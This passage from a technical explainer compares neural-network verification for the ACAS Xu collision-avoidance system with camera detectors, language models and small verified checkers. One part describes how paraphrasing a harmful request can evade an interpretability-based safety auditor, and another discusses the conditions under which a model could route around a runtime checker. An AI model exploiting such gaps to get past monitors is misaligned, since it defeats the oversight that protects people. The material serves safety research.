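American researchers have also explored "overarching properties", a more flexible alternative to a fixed list of development steps. The applicant has to argue that the system has three properties: intent, correctness and innocuity. For the hybrid ACAS Xu, intent means the table's advisories are the right ones to aim for, and correctness means the network and safety net reproduce them. Innocuity means nothing else in the system does unacceptable harm. The network's wrong advisories inside the safety net's boxes would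 pass this test, because the aircraft never uses them.

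## What made verification tractable here and what general-purpose models lack

Researchers could produce much of the evidence that EASA asks for because ACAS Xu is unusually well suited to verification. The network takes five physical measurements, chooses among five advisories and imitates a table that already contains the answers. It is small, its units do simple arithmetic, its weights stay the same in flight, and two distances define the accident it should prevent. Some of these conditions save computing time, but others define what must be proved, and faster computers can't make up for their absence.

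### Five inputs with units and limits

Because the networks have only five inputs, a verifier can divide the whole range of encounters into small boxes and check them one at a time. Cutting each input into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving each one gives about 10^925 boxes. The closed-loop proof for HCAS and the box-by-box comparison with the table both relied on dividing the inputs this way. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes splitting the inputs as a strategy for low-dimensional control tasks, with ACAS Xu as its example.

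The number of inputs can matter more for verification than the size of the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes a set of networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters. Several tools settled all 32 questions about them, though the parameter count overstates the difficulty because many of the weights are zero. Another set covers nine control tasks with two to six inputs and requires proofs over the entire range of states. Three tools settled all 12 of its questions.

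Because the inputs have physical units, engineers can specify a situation as a range of input values, such as an intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 ft away. The inputs also have limits, so a proof over their full ranges covers every input the aircraft will accept, and ordinary code can reject the rest. Pixel values have limits too, but no single pixel measures anything an engineer cares about. Images of an intruder 1,500 ft ahead vary with the light, the weather and the type of aircraft, and nobody can describe them all with ranges of pixel values.

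### A small network with simple units

Each public ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units. Within a small range of encounters, most of them are always on or always off, so a verifier has few cases to search. Larger networks usually leave more cases, and the bounds a verifier computes on their units' values get looser from layer to layer.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin show the second effect with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, which both lie between −2 and 2. The next layer adds these two results to get 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2. A method that tracks only the range of each value gives −4 to 4, because it doesn't account for the fact that the sum and the difference cannot both be 2 at once.

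Better methods keep track of such links, but they need more memory. In one test, a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units used 27 GB of memory on a graphics processor, only about 4 GB of it for that layer's weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin halved the memory per processor by splitting the calculation between two processors, but this forced them to use the cruder method for some of the bounds. For a network with six layers, the final bounds shifted by more than 700. Splitting only the stored weights left the bounds unchanged but cut peak memory by just 34–39%. A second processor at best doubles the available memory, which is little help when a single extra unit can double the number of cases.

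The ReLU units help because a finite number of splits makes the whole network linear. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also multiply computed values by each other, and splitting does not make a product linear. If p and q each range from 0 to 1, the tightest linear bounds on their product when both are 0.5 are 0 and 0.5, although the product is 0.25. Halving both ranges reduces the largest gap between the bounds from 0.5 to 0.125, and further halving reduces it more, but never to zero. A verifier can still prove a property that holds with some margin, but it may never settle one that only just holds.

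### Five answers and a table to check them against

The network has only five possible answers, so the wrong ones in any situation make a short list. A language model that writes 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^1,000 possible answers. A requirement that it never give a harmful answer would need a rule that classifies each of these as harmful or harmless.

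The look-up table gives the right answer for every state on its grid. Researchers used it to count a network's errors, to store corrections and to train new networks. Without a table, engineers can still write properties for cases where the right answer is obvious. Katz and colleagues did this, but their properties covered about 0.02% of the input space.

When even such properties are unavailable, researchers usually verify local robustness instead. This doesn't require a general definition of the right answer, so it works for almost any classifier, but each proof covers only inputs close to one example.

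### An accident that two distances define

Two distances define a near mid-air collision, so Bak and Tran could list all such states and search backwards from them. They also needed equations of motion, which fit on one line for two aircraft in level flight.

The text of a chatbot's medical advice does not determine whether harm occurs, because the same dose can help one patient and injure another. There is also no equation that predicts whether the patient will follow the advice.

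### Weights that stay fixed

A proof covers one set of weights. If engineers retrain the network, they have to verify the new weights, which takes from seconds to days for a public network.

Fixed weights are the condition that general-purpose models can most easily meet, because a developer can freeze a model between releases. But the behaviour of the whole system can still change if the model can run other software, search the web or read notes from earlier sessions. An ACAS Xu network's only input from its own past is the previous advisory, which has five possible values.

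### What a faster verifier could not supply

A verifier that instantly answered every query, for networks of any size and type, would settle nearly everything still open about the ACAS Xu networks. This includes whether they agree with the table between grid points, once engineers had decided which answers to allow there, and whether they are safe at every combination of speeds. For an image classifier, it would settle every question about robustness, but it could not determine whether a photograph shows an aircraft, because that is a question about the world, not the network.

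Property 2 is a small example of a badly chosen specification in ACAS Xu. Nearly every network violated it while behaving acceptably, and more computing power would not have changed that result.

VNN-COMP 2026 adopted VNN-LIB 2.0, a new version of its standard format for writing properties. The new version can express nonlinear conditions and comparisons between several networks. This lets engineers write more requirements precisely, but they still have to know what to require.

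### Detecting aircraft with a camera

Camera-based traffic detection lies between ACAS Xu and a general-purpose model. The task is narrow, but there is no lookup table for the network to approximate and no formal definition of an aircraft in view. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, which EASA and Daedalean studied in 2020 and 2021. The system supplements equipment like TCAS by looking for aircraft that do not transmit their position.

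A camera on the nose takes 12-megapixel images, and ordinary software cuts them into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. For each tile, a neural network outputs boxes around the objects it detects, each with a category, such as rotorcraft or drone, and a confidence between 0 and 1. Conventional tracking software then combines the boxes from successive images into tracks, each with an estimated position and time to collision, and removes some of the false detections.

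One tile has 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 inputs. With 256 brightness levels for each colour, about 10^1,900,000 different tiles are possible. The operating conditions exclude some of them, because the system works only in daylight and good visibility, at least 300 ft above the ground, with the aircraft pitched by no more than 30 degrees and rolled by no more than 60. But nobody can translate these flight limits into limits on the pixels.

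The correct answer is also unclear for some images. Suppose the camera's 4,290 columns of pixels cover 70 degrees. A small aircraft 10 m wide is then about 18 pixels wide at 2 km and less than 2 pixels wide at 20 km. An engineer can require detection within a certain distance, but an aircraft at that distance may be half hidden by cloud or almost the same colour as the ground behind it. People have to label such images one by one, and their labels take the place of a specification.

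The closest formal result in VNN-COMP 2026 concerns a simplified object detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels, which have about a hundredth as many inputs as one of the tiles. The property requires that at least one box still identifies the same object when the pixels change slightly. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved this in 66 of 72 cases. For a set of traffic-sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of 45 cases, and no tool proved the property in any of them.

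#### Replacing the images with a generator

Researchers can also restore some of the missing conditions by training a second network to generate images from a few numbers, connecting it to the network under test, and verifying the two together. One benchmark in the competition uses a generator with five inputs: the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that vary the rest of the scene. The network under test has to estimate the distance from the generated image. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters, but the two best tools settled 20 of 21 questions, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples.

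This restores a small number of inputs, a physical unit and a known right answer, but the proofs apply only to images the generator can produce. They don't cover a low sun or a dirty lens if the generator never produces them, and there is no formal way to show that four numbers capture everything that matters in a real scene.

#### Passing the position to a proved system

Cima and colleagues keep machine learning out of the tracking software to make the safety analysis easier, and the same separation could help with verification. Once the camera system has estimated an intruding aircraft's position, avoiding the aircraft is again a problem with a few physical inputs and a hazard defined by distance. Engineers could assume a maximum position error and prove the avoidance system safe under that assumption.

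The assumption itself rests on tests, and the proof may not hold under realistic errors, as happened with HCAS. An aircraft that the camera misses altogether is a worse problem, because no bound on position errors covers it.

### The largest networks that verifiers can handle

The following VNN-COMP 2026 results are for α,β-CROWN. Every image property holds if the classification stays the same for all pixel changes within given limits.

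| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Two CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |

VGGNet16 has ten thousand times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, yet the winning verifier proved every property. This is partly because some properties allow only one pixel to change, so at most three inputs vary, fewer than in ACAS Xu. Others allow more pixels to change, up to all of them. The result shows that a verifier can process a network of this size, but not that VGGNet16 recognises objects reliably.

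The vision transformers are less than a thousandth the size of VGGNet16, and 77 of their questions remained open. Each question allows every pixel to change by up to one brightness level. The benchmark's designers had already simplified the transformers by using few layers and replacing layer normalisation, a standard operation, with one that is easier to verify. They had also removed the easiest questions, so the success rate can't be compared directly with VGGNet16's.

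Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark is poorly suited to testing it because its designers had removed most questions with counterexamples. If a tool wrongly reported "proved" every time, its errors might go undetected. On two other benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, the organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this tends to make it less accurate. One benchmark uses such networks to classify images from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten categories. When pixels may change by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels, one network classifies 84% of the original images correctly, and α,β-CROWN can certify 66% as both correct and robust. For a network trained for changes of up to 8 levels, the figures are 57% and 35%. Even with these networks, up to 14% of the verification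 questions hit the 1,000-second time limit.

### Language models

There are 100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. An ACAS Xu network has about 10^48 possible inputs. Both are far too many to test one by one, but a verifier for ACAS Xu can cover many inputs at once by checking a range of distances or speeds.

Unlike the inputs to ACAS Xu, tokens do not form continuous numerical ranges. They are discrete, and two tokens with neighbouring numbers in the vocabulary may have unrelated meanings. A language model therefore converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, this list has 768 numbers, so 1,000 tokens become 768,000 inputs. A verifier can work with ranges of these numbers, but almost none of the points in those ranges correspond to text.

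Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, verified properties of attention heads in GPT-2. An attention head calculates, for each token, how much weight to give to the others. The property was that the token with the most weight stays the same when every number in the embeddings changes by up to a small amount ε. They tested two heads in the first layer that earlier research had identified as detectors of repeated words, using 60 prompts:

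| ε | Certified for one head | Certified for the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 60 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| 0.001 | 57 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The difference between the two heads is useful to researchers who want to understand the model, but it covers very little as a safety guarantee. Even a change of 0.002 is only about 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the region around each prompt contains no other text.

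Zhang and colleagues also applied their method beyond the first layer and to a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters. On that model, it certified 41.1% of cases, taking about 45 minutes per sample, while a search for counterexamples suggested that the property might hold in up to 90.9%. For these deeper results, they estimated part of the approximation error by sampling and multiplied it by a safety factor. They found no counterexamples to the certificates in 450 tests, but sampling can miss the largest error, so these results are weaker than the proofs for ACAS Xu.

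Real changes of wording are much harder to verify. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) considers every way of replacing words in a sentence with synonyms. It studies the small stand-in networks that researchers train to imitate one layer of a language model. Only a few units in a stand-in are active at a time, and each has a readable label, such as one for growing pathogens. A safety auditor might block a request when this label appears. In the paper's example, a paraphrase of such a request activates units with labels about workplace culture instead, so the auditor would let it through.

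Ladner and Althoff's verifier calculates how far a stand-in can differ from the real layer when words are replaced with synonyms. For one type of stand-in in GPT-2's first layer, it proved that no value differs by more than about 1, which is roughly as much as the synonyms change the layer's own values. Results were worse for later layers. Retraining the stand-in for the sixth layer reduced the proved difference by about 90%, but the verifier could still guarantee only two or three of its 20 most active labels. Ladner and Althoff also had to treat each layer separately, because the verifiers do not yet scale to the complete model.

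Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next token in 21% of cases. It is hard to say how many of these changes were mistakes, because synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing and many sentences have several reasonable continuations. For ACAS Xu, an engineer would check whether a changed output was a mistake by looking up the correct one in the table.

By 2026, the published proofs for language models dealt with small models, and they covered either inputs close to a single prompt or the accuracy of stand-ins. A requirement such as "never help anyone make a weapon" covers every prompt, and nobody has written it in a form that a verifier could check.

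### The dispute over guaranteed safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless argues that developers should aim for proofs about powerful AI systems. Its co-authors include Barrett, one of the five researchers behind Reluplex. The paper's framework has three parts: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The closed-loop proofs for HCAS fit this framework well. Their world model is the equations of motion, and their specification rules out near mid-air collisions.

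The ACAS Xu results give some support to the case for formal verification, because the backward search found a collision at an ownship speed for which random simulation had found none. Such rare failures matter more in a general-purpose model, because people search for prompts that make it misbehave. Testing can miss a prompt like that, whereas a proof would rule it out.

A general-purpose model could also design a small controller for a specific task, and a verifier could check the controller instead of the whole model. The model's size would then not matter, because a correct proof holds no matter what designed the controller.

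AI may also greatly reduce the work needed to build verifiers. Two researchers created Vibecheck, the runner-up in VNN-COMP 2026, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, compared with 3,164 for the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it. But eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. As more verifiers are written quickly, it therefore becomes more important to have independently checkable proofs, which the organisers hope to require eventually.

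Critics doubt that the other two parts of the framework can be built. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols and that any model of the physical world is an approximation. Detailed predictions also need detailed data about the current state of the world, which is often unavailable, particularly where human bodies or minds are involved. A guarantee about a real machine also depends on inspections to confirm that the machine still matches the one in the proof.

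Collision avoidance is about as favourable as physical problems get for verification, since it involves two aircraft with known equations of motion. Even so, the proofs for HCAS and VCAS failed when turn rate or acceleration varied slightly. Verification against a world model that includes markets, laboratories and people therefore seems far out of reach.

Supporters can reply that the framework is meant to guarantee safety only relative to a world model, and that all engineering relies on approximate models. The assumptions of a proof are at least explicit, so engineers know what to monitor. They can also make a model more cautious by allowing a range of behaviour instead of one predicted path. If the proof then fails, they can change the system, as Julian and Kochenderfer did when they retrained the HCAS networks.

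This reply is convincing for tasks like collision avoidance. For general-purpose models, the disagreement is about whether a world model can include enough of the ways harm occurs and still be precise enough to prove anything. A model that allows every possible human reaction to a text will include harmful reactions to almost every text. A narrower model would have to predict which reactions actually occur, and no one has equations for that.

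Some researchers accept a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof. Two of the tools in the competition can use conformal prediction, which runs a network on sampled inputs and derives a limit on how often its outputs will fall outside a given range. The method scales to larger networks because it does not analyse their weights. But the limit holds only if future inputs resemble the sample, and a person searching for a harmful prompt deliberately picks unusual ones.

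### Verifying only a small checker

A more modest proposal is to leave the general-purpose model unverified and put a small, verified program between it and the outside world. This program checks each action the model proposes and either allows it or replaces it with a safe alternative. Boeing's experimental collision-avoidance network is similarly paired with a monitor and a backup planner.

For collision avoidance, this can work well. Take the head-on encounter from the first section, in which both aircraft fly at 600 ft/s, and suppose a general-purpose model controls the ownship. The checker doesn't need to understand the model's reasoning. It only has to calculate whether a strong turn would still be enough if the model's next action turned out to be a mistake:

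| Time left before the aircraft meet | Sideways distance from a strong turn | Still avoids a near mid-air collision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | about 1,500 ft | yes |
| 6 s | about 560 ft | yes |
| 5 s | about 390 ft | no |

The checker could let the model do anything that preserves this escape, then take over about six seconds before the aircraft would meet. A real checker would need a larger margin to allow for sensor errors and an intruder that turns. Its calculation would still use only the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft, so engineers could verify it with the methods described earlier.

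Besides the proof, the arrangement requires that the model have no way to move the aircraft except through the checker. The measurements must come from sensors that the model cannot alter. A safe alternative must also be available at every moment, which is easier to arrange for two aircraft in open sky than for a drone between buildings. If the positions come from a camera, the whole system's safety again depends on an unverified network, the one that interprets the images.

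The same idea applies to other hazards that depend on a few measurable quantities. For example, a checker can cap an infusion pump's dose or an account's total daily payments. But it prevents only the hazard it measures, so a payment below the cap can still go to a fraudster.

#### Text that persuades

Text causes harm through what a reader believes and does afterwards. Suppose a model writes a message urging a customer to move her savings to a new account today. The message helps her if her bank has closed the old account, but she loses the money if the new account belongs to a thief. The text is the same in both cases, so a checker given only the text cannot distinguish them, however thoroughly engineers have verified the checker.

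A checker could still look for certain kinds of content. One benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 contains two small text classifiers that its designers propose as filters for larger language systems. One recognises when a user asks whether the chatbot is human, and the other deals with medical questions. Each has only about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. Both leading tools settled all 1,080 verification questions about them, finding proofs for 418 and counterexamples for 662.

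The benchmark verifies only the small classifier, not the separate, much larger language model that first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. For each sentence, the designers generated rewordings and drew a box around the resulting numbers. The proof covers every point in the box, but a new rewording may fall outside it. The box may also contain sentences with a different meaning, for which the required answer would be wrong. Verifying the classifier therefore still leaves the step that converts sentences into numbers without a specification.

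#### Code that runs elsewhere

Code looks more promising, because it has a precise meaning. Some of its effects are also easy to control while it runs on the developer's own machines, where the operating system can restrict which files it opens and which network addresses it contacts. A small checker can enforce these limits without analysing the program. As in the aircraft example, the hazard has to pass through a few operations that the checker can observe.

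Those limits no longer apply once a user copies the code to another computer. A checker would have to predict the program's behaviour in advance, and Rice's theorem shows that no method can do this correctly for every program. A cautious checker can reject any program it cannot prove safe, but it will also reject many harmless ones.

The checker also needs a definition of "safe" that applies to an unfamiliar computer. Deleting all files older than 30 days may be routine maintenance on one server but destroy the only copy of a hospital's records on another. The checker could prove that a program deletes exactly those files, but the proof would be equally valid on both servers, so it wouldn't show whether the deletion is safe.
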